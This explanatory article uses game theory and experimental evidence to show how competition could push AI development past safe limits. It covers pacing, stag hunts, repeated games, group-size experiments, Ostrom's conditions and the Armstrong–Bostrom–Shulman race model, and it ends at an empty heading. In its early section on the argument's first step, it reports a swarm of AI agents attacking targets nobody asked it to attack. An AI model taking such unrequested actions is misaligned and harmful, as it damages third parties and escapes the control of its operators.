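# How Failures of Coordination Could Carry AI Development Past Safe Limits

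## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) fear one in their own field. Companies, researchers and governments might all prefer a slower and safer course, yet still develop the technology past the point where anyone can control it, because none of them expects the others to hold back. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement signed by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

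Three terms recur in the debate. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. The safe limit is the level of AI capability beyond which the safeguards available at the time no longer keep the risk acceptable. These safeguards include methods for training a model to behave as intended, tests that catch it when it does not, computer security, and public bodies that can respond when something goes wrong. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the word in this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

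The safe limit rises as safeguards improve. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds this moving limit into an economic model of two competing firms. Each firm picks a speed of development between zero and some maximum, while a "safety threshold" rises at a fixed rate slower than that maximum. The risk of disaster is zero as long as the better of the two firms' AI models is at or below the threshold, and above it the risk grows with the distance. Pacing therefore means advancing at the same speed as the threshold. Overshooting is hard to undo because, even if a firm stops development, the AI models it already has remain dangerous until safeguards catch up. The economic model makes the problem look easier than it is by assuming that both firms can see where the threshold lies, whereas real developers have to guess, and their guesses differ.

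### The argument step by step

1. At some level of capability, AI systems outrun the safeguards available at that time.
2. Progress towards that level depends on people, chips and money. People can withhold all of these, so they can in principle govern its speed.
3. Governing the speed requires many parties to hold back together, because a party that slows down alone leaves the frontier to the others.
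4. Each party has reasons of its own to continue.
5. So some of them probably will continue, and AI passes the safe limit even if hardly anyone wanted it to.

The first step is a claim about technology, and someone who expects safeguards to keep up however fast AI develops can reject the argument here, whatever they think of rivalry. Amodei supports the claim with two developments from 2026. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement once it needs little or no human work. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could do much more.

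The fifth step includes the word "probably" because the first four don't make failure certain. How likely failure is depends on the details of the parties' reasons for continuing.

People often confuse this argument with the claim that AI progress is too fast or too powerful for anyone to stop. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of that claim in *Technological Singularity* (1993), where he said that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. But his reason was that each advance in automation gives such a large economic and military advantage over rivals that a ban merely leaves it to somebody else. That reason doesn't apply to people who can rely on one another to stop. Much talk of inevitability rests on the same reasoning. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, finds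 "a collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that if the technology is possible then someone will sooner or later build it (Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*).

The coordination argument holds that people could slow AI development but fail to, because of what each party expects of the others and stands to lose. If this is right, inspections, penalties or a credible agreement could change the result, whereas if nobody could slow AI down, the sensible course would be to prepare for its arrival. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports the coordination view, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what builders and societies choose to do rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. The lack of a slowdown so far is weak evidence about whether one is possible, because it partly reflects how few people have pressed for one. AI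 Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* observes that people worried about extinction from AI have mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing progress.

### The parties and what each gains by going on

Companies have the most visible reasons not to slow down. The media scholar Dave Karpf describes a handful of technology firms racing for market share and investors' money. Anthropic was ahead at that moment, preparing to sell shares to the public and speaking of a potential market of $30 trillion (Karpf, 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Karpf doubts that a firm in such a position should set the pace for the industry, even if its fears are sincere. Investors can also punish restraint quickly. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies spoke in favour of slowing down, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list at valuations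 above a trillion dollars.

Individual researchers' reasons are partly separate from their employers'. Two of them are the appeal of the work itself, which led Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to call the prospect of discovery "too sweet", and the good the work might do. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes this will think that delay means more deaths, but can still fear the outcome of AI development. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, for example, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

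Governments gain economic growth and strategic position from AI development. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could make up as much as 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown would affect much more than the AI companies. Strategic rivalry also discourages governments from slowing down. The American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, objected that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced more than $53 billion of investment on a path to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost everything of economic value. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quote this objection as typical of the critics they set out to answer.

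Some outsiders accept no limit, such as a state that never joined the agreement, a developer who rejects its premise, or a group working in secret. They gain ground when others hold back. Roussel and colleagues model a situation they call "subversion", in which a cautious leader chooses to pause while a state that is behind sees a small opening to overtake and races ahead. This is awkward for everyone else because their own restraint creates the opening.

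Timing may strengthen all of these motives. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests, without measuring the effect, that a party may act to avoid falling behind, which it sees as a certain and immediate loss, and neglect the risk of catastrophe, which it sees as a possible and later one.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Whether step 4 leads to step 5 is a question for game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. The game goes back to a 1950 experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, for whom defecting means confessing.

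Here two AI companies take the place of the prisoners, and each can slow down or race. For each outcome, the first number is its value to company A and the second is its value to company B, with higher numbers better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. The exact numbers do not matter as long as their order stays the same.

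Each player only has to know its own payoffs to reach this conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. Trust therefore doesn't solve the problem. Even if A were certain that B would keep a promise to slow down, A would still race, because racing would give it 4 and slowing down only 3.

A fine of more than 1 point for racing would remedy this. Racing alone would then yield less than 3 and racing together less than 0, so slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other player does. Without an enforced penalty of this size, a promise to slow down would not remove either player's incentive to race.

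### The stag hunt

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau told a short story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a passing hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, argued that philosophers had neglected the game in this story in favour of the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will hold back too. With Skyrms's numbers, and AI companies in place of hunters, the table looks like this:

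| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, if both companies slow down, each gets 4, and neither would gain by racing instead, because racing yields only 3. If both are racing, neither has a reason to slow down alone, because its payoff would drop from 3 to 0. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only its own move. This game has two, a good one in which both companies slow down and a bad one in which both race.

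Which outcome the companies reach depends on what each believes the other will do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average, because A gets 4 if B also slows down and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3 whatever B does. A therefore does better by slowing down only if 4*p* is greater than 3, that is, if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to slow down. If A thinks the probability is 50%, it expects 2 from slowing down and 3 from racing, so it races, even though both companies would prefer that both slow down. Skyrms concludes that rational players can reach the better outcome but "need a measure of trust to do so".

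Reassurance can be enough to make a company slow down in this game, whereas the other game required enforcement. If evidence makes A 80% confident that the other company will slow down, up from 70%, the average value of slowing down rises from 2.8 to 3.2, and slowing down becomes A's best choice. Reducing the loss to a company that slows down alone also helps. If that outcome were worth 2 instead of 0, the confidence A needs would fall from 75% to 50%.

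The more companies there are, the harder it is for each to trust that all the others will hold back. Skyrms notes the same problem among hunters when the hunt fails unless everyone takes part. If a company had four rivals that decided independently, it would have to think each one about 93% likely to hold back to be 75% sure that all four would.

### Which game AI developers are in

In a later lecture, Skyrms turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by changing only one number, the reward for defecting against someone who cooperates. In AI development, fear of disaster can do the reverse and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

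Suppose that racing by either company exposes both to a catastrophe, and that each counts the expected loss (the probability of the catastrophe times the harm it would do) as *L* points. Subtracting *L* from every outcome of the prisoner's dilemma above in which somebody races leaves joint restraint worth 3 and makes racing alone worth 4 − *L*. If *L* is greater than 1, a company that expects restraint from its rival does better to show restraint too. A company that expects its rival to race still does better to race, since 1 − *L* is more than 0 − *L*. The game is now a stag hunt. Slowing down is the better choice for a company if it thinks the probability that its rival will also slow down is above 1/*L*, which is 50% if *L* is 2 and 25% if *L* is 4. This calculation assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer adds enough, slowing down is the better choice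 even against a rival that races.

Roussel and colleagues reach similar results for two states with a more elaborate model, which assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When states fear a loss of control less than a rival's victory, and especially when they are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race. As the feared loss grows, the game becomes one of trust, and if it grows further, both states pause out of self-interest. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it already is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports that view (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It traces the case for racing to the assumption of a prisoner's dilemma and adds that racing itself makes opponents more likely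 to race.

These results depend on how large each party believes *L* to be, and the parties may disagree. Both can end up racing even if only one believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B puts *L* at 0.5 and A puts it at 3. B will race whatever A does. A would prefer that both hold back, but it can see that B will race, so it races too.

The companies may also not want the limit at all. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and in their model a low enough risk makes racing more profitable for both firms than pacing. Since both firms prefer the race, it is not a coordination failure between them, but it harms everyone else. At intermediate risk, both firms would be better off pacing, yet either pattern can sustain itself, much as in a stag hunt. In one worked example, a leading firm that slows down temporarily while its rival never slows ends up only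 about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, but that is enough to rule out the slowdown. At high risk, it is no longer stable for both firms to race at all times.

Martin reports that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. That description fits the stag hunt better, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a company would race even with that assurance. If Martin has the companies' attitude right, they are closer to agreement than the label suggests, though what a firm says about its willingness to hold back is weak evidence of its payoffs.

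Both tables leave out a good deal, including everything that happens after the first move, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* contends that the two games are usually inadequate models of relations between states. The games still help identify what to look for. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* found cooperation between states more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting others gains little, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. It is hard for one side alone to create that mutual expectation. When the American companies spoke in favor of pacing in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

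## Why groups break limits that all their members want

The payoff tables above describe a single decision, but AI developers face the same decision again with every new model, so they can respond later to cheating. Whether this keeps a group within a limit depends on how much its members care about the future, how soon they notice cheating, how many of them there are, and how precisely they know where the danger begins.

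### Restraint that rests on future dealings

Suppose two companies play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each follows the rule of slowing down until the other races, then racing forever. A company that cheats gains 1 point in that round, getting 4 instead of 3. But both companies race from then on, so it loses 2 points in every later round, getting 1 instead of 3.

Later points count for less than present ones. Let *w* be the weight a company puts on the next round, so that a point in the next round is worth *w* points now, a point in the round after that is worth *w*², and so on. The loss from cheating is then 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ + …, which adds up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Slowing down is at least as good as cheating if this loss is no smaller than the gain:

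2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1, which means *w* ≥ 1/3

So a company that cares about the next round at least a third as much as about this one can keep to the limit out of self-interest, without a court or inspector, provided it expects its rival to follow the same rule. Economists call general results like this folk theorems. *The Tragedy of Productivity* says they require patient players who can detect and punish cheating well enough, and it leaves open whether AI development meets those conditions.

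The calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If the rival notices only after *k* rounds, the cheater gains 1 point in each of those rounds and the losses start later, so the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. A weight of 0.5 is enough when *k* is 1 but not when *k* is 2, because 0.5² is 0.25. The weight must be at least 0.76 for restraint to survive a delay of four rounds, and 0.91 for twelve rounds.

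AI companies can hide a lot of progress for a while because they use models internally that outsiders have not seen. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their economic model and find that it makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

The chance of a decisive breakthrough makes restraint harder to sustain. If one company gets so far ahead that nothing its rival does afterwards matters, the game ends and the rival can't punish it for cheating. The weight a company gives the next round is therefore how much it cares about the future multiplied by the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose a company would give the next round a weight of 0.9 if the game were certain to continue. If each round carries a 40% chance that a breakthrough ends the game, the weight drops to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. That is still enough to support restraint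 if rivals notice cheating after one round, but not if they need two, because the weight is then 0.54², or about 0.29.

Disaster also ends the game, but fear of it encourages restraint, as the calculation with *L* showed. Whether a company holds back therefore depends largely on which ending it thinks is more likely if it races.

Each company would punish a violation of the limit by racing, so a false alarm could start the race that both wanted the limit to prevent.

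Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long such a threat might sustain a pause between a leading country and a follower. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development after two years can advance faster than it could have on the first day. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start but fewer than 6 months after two years. A voluntary agreement holds only while this catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, which is until about month 19. Because the catch-up time shrinks by roughly one month every four months, each month that a government takes to react would end the agreement about four months sooner. The dates are less certain than the direction of the effect because the inputs are assumptions rather than measurements.

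Laboratory results fit this theory fairly well. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had people play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. When players could change their move at any instant, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, the rate was less than half as high, and in games with a single move it was close to zero. Cooperation rose almost in proportion as the rounds got shorter. The same two players with the same payoffs can behave very differently depending on how fast each can respond to the other.

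Patience and quick detection make restraint possible but don't guarantee it. If each company expects the other to race forever, neither gains by slowing down, however patient it is. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation declined as players gained experience when repetition was too weak to support it. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), found that cooperation was more likely when repetition was strong enough, but still not guaranteed. Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, but the players still have to trust each other.

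### Large groups and the weakest link

The best-known test of that kind of trust removed any temptation to cheat. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students play a "minimum effort" game. In each round, every player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, standing for effort, without talking to the others. Earnings depended on the player's own number and the lowest number chosen in the group. If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30. A player who chose 1 was sure of $0.70, but a player who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if anyone else chose 1. After each round, the experimenters announced only the lowest number.

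Everyone does best if all choose 7, and no player can gain by choosing another number when the rest choose 7. Yet Weber (2006) reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that in all seven large groups, the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round after the third. Crawford (1991) reports in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that 72% of the players, not just one in each group, had come down to 1 within ten rounds.

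The players understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% chose it immediately and 96% had done so by the fifth round. After the experimenters restored the cost of effort, 84% of the players were choosing 1 again within five rounds, even though they had just watched one another choose 7.

As in the stag hunt, trust gets harder as the group grows. If the others choose only between 7 and 1, then 7 pays more on average when the chance that *all* of them choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, a player only has to think the other person is more than 50% likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15 whose members decide independently, a player has to think each of the 14 others is more than 95% likely to do so.

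Pairs did much better in practice. Of 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome. When players changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner mattered as well as the small group size. The table shows fifth-round results that Weber collected from several studies of the same kind of game.

| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
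|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Pacing AI is a weakest-link problem of this sort, because the fastest developer sets the frontier however slowly the others go. If the pattern carries over to AI, two governments are much more likely to keep to a shared limit than half a dozen companies. The drop in successful coordination from two players to three is especially discouraging, because a third serious contender is easy to imagine.

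There are good reasons not to generalize too far from these failures. Devetag and Ortmann's review of later experiments, *When and Why?*, confirmed that other laboratories had reproduced the collapse, but concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside the laboratory and outside it. Groups did better when the best outcome paid more, when effort cost less, and when players had more rounds to move gradually towards the best outcome, but communication helped most. In one two-player stag hunt, joint success paid 1,000 points and the safe choice 800, so a player needed to be 80% confident that the other would cooperate. Failure was widespread when the players could not communicate and still significant when only one could send a message, but it disappeared when both could.

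AI developers can talk to each other, so experiments on students who could not communicate probably overstate how hard it is for developers to coordinate. But Weber notes that coordination remains hard in large groups even with communication.

Weber's own experiment suggests that starting small is another way to avoid this failure. Five groups that started with 12 players all failed in the usual way. Other groups started with two players and added newcomers on a schedule that everyone knew, until they too had 12. Several of these groups stayed above the worst outcome, and some stayed at the best one, when the newcomers had seen the group's record, but every group failed when they had not. For AI, this favours starting a pact with the two most important parties and admitting others once it has a visible record of success, rather than waiting for everybody to join at once.

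### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the minimum effort game, the worst outcome is only a smaller payment. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a game that more closely resembles a catastrophe, which *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes. Six people each received €40 and in each of ten rounds could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund for climate protection. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost the remainder with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

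A player who contributes a fair share of the target gives €20 and keeps €20. In the 90% version, a player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps only €4 on average, so everyone does much better if the group reaches the target. Only about half the groups reached it. Failure makes sense in the 10% version, because a player who gives nothing keeps €36 on average and the group was better off taking the risk. The failures in the 90% version are more troubling. Each player could see that the group needed the money but could also hope that someone else would provide it.

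*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, a later experiment with the same kind of game, again found that group size mattered at first. In the first game, 60% of groups of six reached their target, compared with 33% of groups of 18. In the final game, the difference was not statistically significant.

All these players knew exactly how much they had to collect. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied that knowledge in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew where the dangerous threshold lay, fear of crossing it made successful cooperation "virtually assured". Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed. The failures in Milinski's groups show that "virtually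 assured" is too strong as a general rule, but the contrast between the two kinds of uncertainty is important.

An example with invented numbers shows where the contrast comes from. Ten developers can each give up some months of progress, and each loses 1 point for every month it gives up. If they give up too few months in total, a catastrophe takes 20 points from each of them. Suppose they know that a total of 50 months will prevent the catastrophe and that anything less will not. If each plans to give up 5, a developer that gives up only 4 saves 1 point but loses 20 in the catastrophe. So once the developers expect each other to give up 5 months, each does best by giving up 5 too.

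Now suppose that the required total could lie anywhere between 25 and 75 months, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each month given up lowers the probability of catastrophe by only 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 points to each developer. A developer still loses 1 point by giving up a month, so each prefers to leave it to the others. The same month is worth 4 points to the ten together. So nobody gives up anything and each developer loses 20 points, when they could have been completely safe for 7.5 points each.

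Doubt about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss from the catastrophe is equally likely to be 10 points or 30, the average is still 20, so a developer that cares about averages makes the same choice as before.

AI development resembles the uncertain version more than any of the other games. Developers have to guess where the safe limit lies, partly because the reliability of their safeguards is hard to measure. Each can sincerely believe that one more step is safe, and will usually be right, since a single step adds only a little risk. They could agree on a limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training, but going slightly over it would not bring certain disaster. Some other penalty would therefore have to replace the fear that holds people back from a known threshold for disaster.

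Research that locates the danger more precisely can also make cooperation easier, even if the danger itself is no smaller. In the example, if better tests narrowed the range from 50 months to 15, giving up a month within it would be worth 1.3 points to the developer that did so, and holding back would again be in its interest.

### From students to companies and states

Most of the players in these experiments had little at stake. In Van Huyck's, undergraduates at Texas A&M University could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. Putting a trillion-dollar company or a country's safety at risk would not necessarily make people choose higher numbers, because the cautious choice in the minimum effort game is 1, the lowest. If every payment were multiplied by a million, a player who cares about average earnings would still need to be 50% sure that everyone else would choose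 a high number, and one who fears losses would need to be more sure than before.

Companies and governments also differ from students in who makes the decision, and the evidence on how this affects coordination is mixed. *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) found that teams coordinate with each other more efficiently than individuals do. This is encouraging for companies, since coordination outside the laboratory is often between teams. But in the experiment with representatives, groups of six people playing on behalf of others reached the target in only 33% of first games, compared with 60% for groups of six playing for themselves. The representatives also contributed less in those games, perhaps because acting for a group made them more competitive, though total contributions no longer differed in later games. A chief executive who answers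 to shareholders, or a president who answers to voters, is closer to these representatives than to a student who plays only for himself or herself.

The timing of the reward also differs. Players usually collect their money at the end of the session, while the main reward for AI restraint would be avoiding a disaster years later. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports a further experiment by Milinski's team, in which people cooperated less when the reward was a few weeks away and less still when it went to future generations. This delay would probably make cooperation on AI restraint harder than in the ordinary laboratory game.

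Communication can probably help groups keep to limits they all want. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages about mood and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups. The messages helped cooperative players persevere after a poor start, but did not change the behaviour of the real free riders. Negotiators may therefore gain more from reassuring willing parties than from arguing with unwilling ones. Reassurance helps less when a single unwilling party can push the AI frontier past the limit.

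Even in the laboratory, results from groups of one size do not always hold for groups of another. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2023) used a game modelled on a bank run. They found that when the better choice was risky enough, the results from groups of ten did not predict those from larger groups, which settled only on the worse outcome.

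Experiments are good evidence that people who understand a game and want the same result can still fail to reach it, and reasonable evidence about which changes help. They cannot establish the odds in a particular case. The success of 12 of 14 pairs of students, for example, is no basis for estimating the chance that the United States and China would succeed.

### Shared resources that users managed well

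Evidence from communities whose livelihoods were at stake is more hopeful. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, where the standard theory predicted that everyone would take too much. Many had kept the resource in good condition for generations, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Around Valencia in Spain, farmers took irrigation water in turn. Monitoring took almost no extra effort, because the next farmer in line was already waiting at the ditch and had good reason to notice if the one before took too long.

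In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared such successes with failures and identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Frontier AI fully meets few of them.

| Condition in Ostrom's successful cases | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Partly met. Few organisations can afford to build frontier models, but the knowledge spreads. In Gan's scenario a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. |
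| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs in proportion to benefits | Not yet met. Leaders and followers would lose different things in a slowdown, and they have not agreed on a fair division. |
| A say in the rules for those who must follow them | Within reach for companies and governments. Most of the people exposed to the risk would have no direct say. |
| Monitors who watch both the users and the resource, and answer to the users | Weak. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they have more trouble seeing a new algorithm or an unreleased model. |
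| Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences | A poor fit. A small first penalty will not deter a company or state that expects one offence to win the whole contest. |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Available inside some countries through courts and regulators, but missing between rival powers. |
| Outside authorities that let users make their own rules | Doubtful for companies, since competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce. |
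| For large systems, several layers of organisation, each within the next | Possible. Company rules could sit inside national laws and those inside a treaty, but the top layer does not exist. |

Several of these gaps are political and could close. Governments could exempt safety agreements from competition law or set up a body to settle disputes. The last condition has some laboratory support. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* used a version of Milinski's game in which nine players had to collect €180, either as a single group or in three subgroups of three. As the title indicates, the results favoured Ostrom's idea that small units can achieve much of what a large agreement would. This fits the evidence on group size, but small groups that cooperate well still fail if a developer outside all of them races ahead.

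Small penalties suit AI development poorly, and this problem is harder to fix because it comes from the nature of the resource. A farmer who took too much water damaged part of a neighbour's harvest, and everyone could correct the rule the next season. Ostrom's communities had decades to learn how much their pasture or river could bear. An AI developer that goes too far may do irreversible harm, so the parties would have to get the limit roughly right before anyone had seen what happens beyond it.

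## How rivalry makes developers give up safety

In the games so far, each company either slowed down or raced. Real developers also choose how careful to be. A company can spend six months or six weeks testing a new AI system, or release it untested, and less testing means an earlier release. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Most later work on AI races extends or criticizes their model.

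### The Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model

In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Dropping every precaution therefore raises a team's score as much as one more point of capability would.

If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safety level of 0.6, for instance, means a 40% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never finish building their AI.

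In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams with enmity above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

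Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more relative to risk-taking. If *μ* is 10, two teams differ by more than three points on average, so a safety shortcut worth at most one point rarely changes the winner. If *μ* is 0.1, even a small shortcut can almost always change the winner. As *μ* approaches 0, the teams take no precautions in equilibrium.

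### Two teams that can see each other

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*. By going just below it, the follower would win and succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *Δ*, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore gains by overtaking if

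*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > *Δ*/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or 1 if *Δ*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 instead, the follower could win with almost 0.5, which it would prefer to the 0.4 it would get by letting the leader win.

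If both teams took every precaution, the leader would still win, by 0.3 points. With enmity of 0.5, the leader would then get 1 instead of 0.6, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.3. Both end up worse off because the leader can't rely on the follower to stay careful, so this is a coordination failure in the strict sense. At full enmity, however, the follower gets nothing whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so it has no reason of its own to agree to precautions.

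### When knowledge and extra rivals add to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the case where no team knows any capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, *s*, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again capped at 1.

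If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, similar reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same cap. Stronger teams are more careful because they are more likely to be ahead.

The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give in six cases.

| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
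| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Greater enmity between teams either makes the race more dangerous or leaves the risk unchanged. The race is at least as safe when skill counts for more in deciding who wins. It is also at least as safe when teams have no idea how they compare with their rivals as when they know more, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would help them.

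Revealing teams' capabilities to one another raises the danger when skill or enmity is high, but can lower it when both are low, as in the third row. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, even a very strong team cuts its precautions if another is close behind.

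The last two rows show the effect of adding teams when skill matters a lot. Going from two teams to five more than doubles the danger if teams can see each other's capabilities, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. But it lowers the danger if capabilities are secret, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In most other cases more teams mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. Using a different model, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) similarly found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed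 safety concerns. Most of these programmes matter little if everyone can see who is ahead, because how careful the leader is then depends only on its lead over the runner-up.

### Luck in the race

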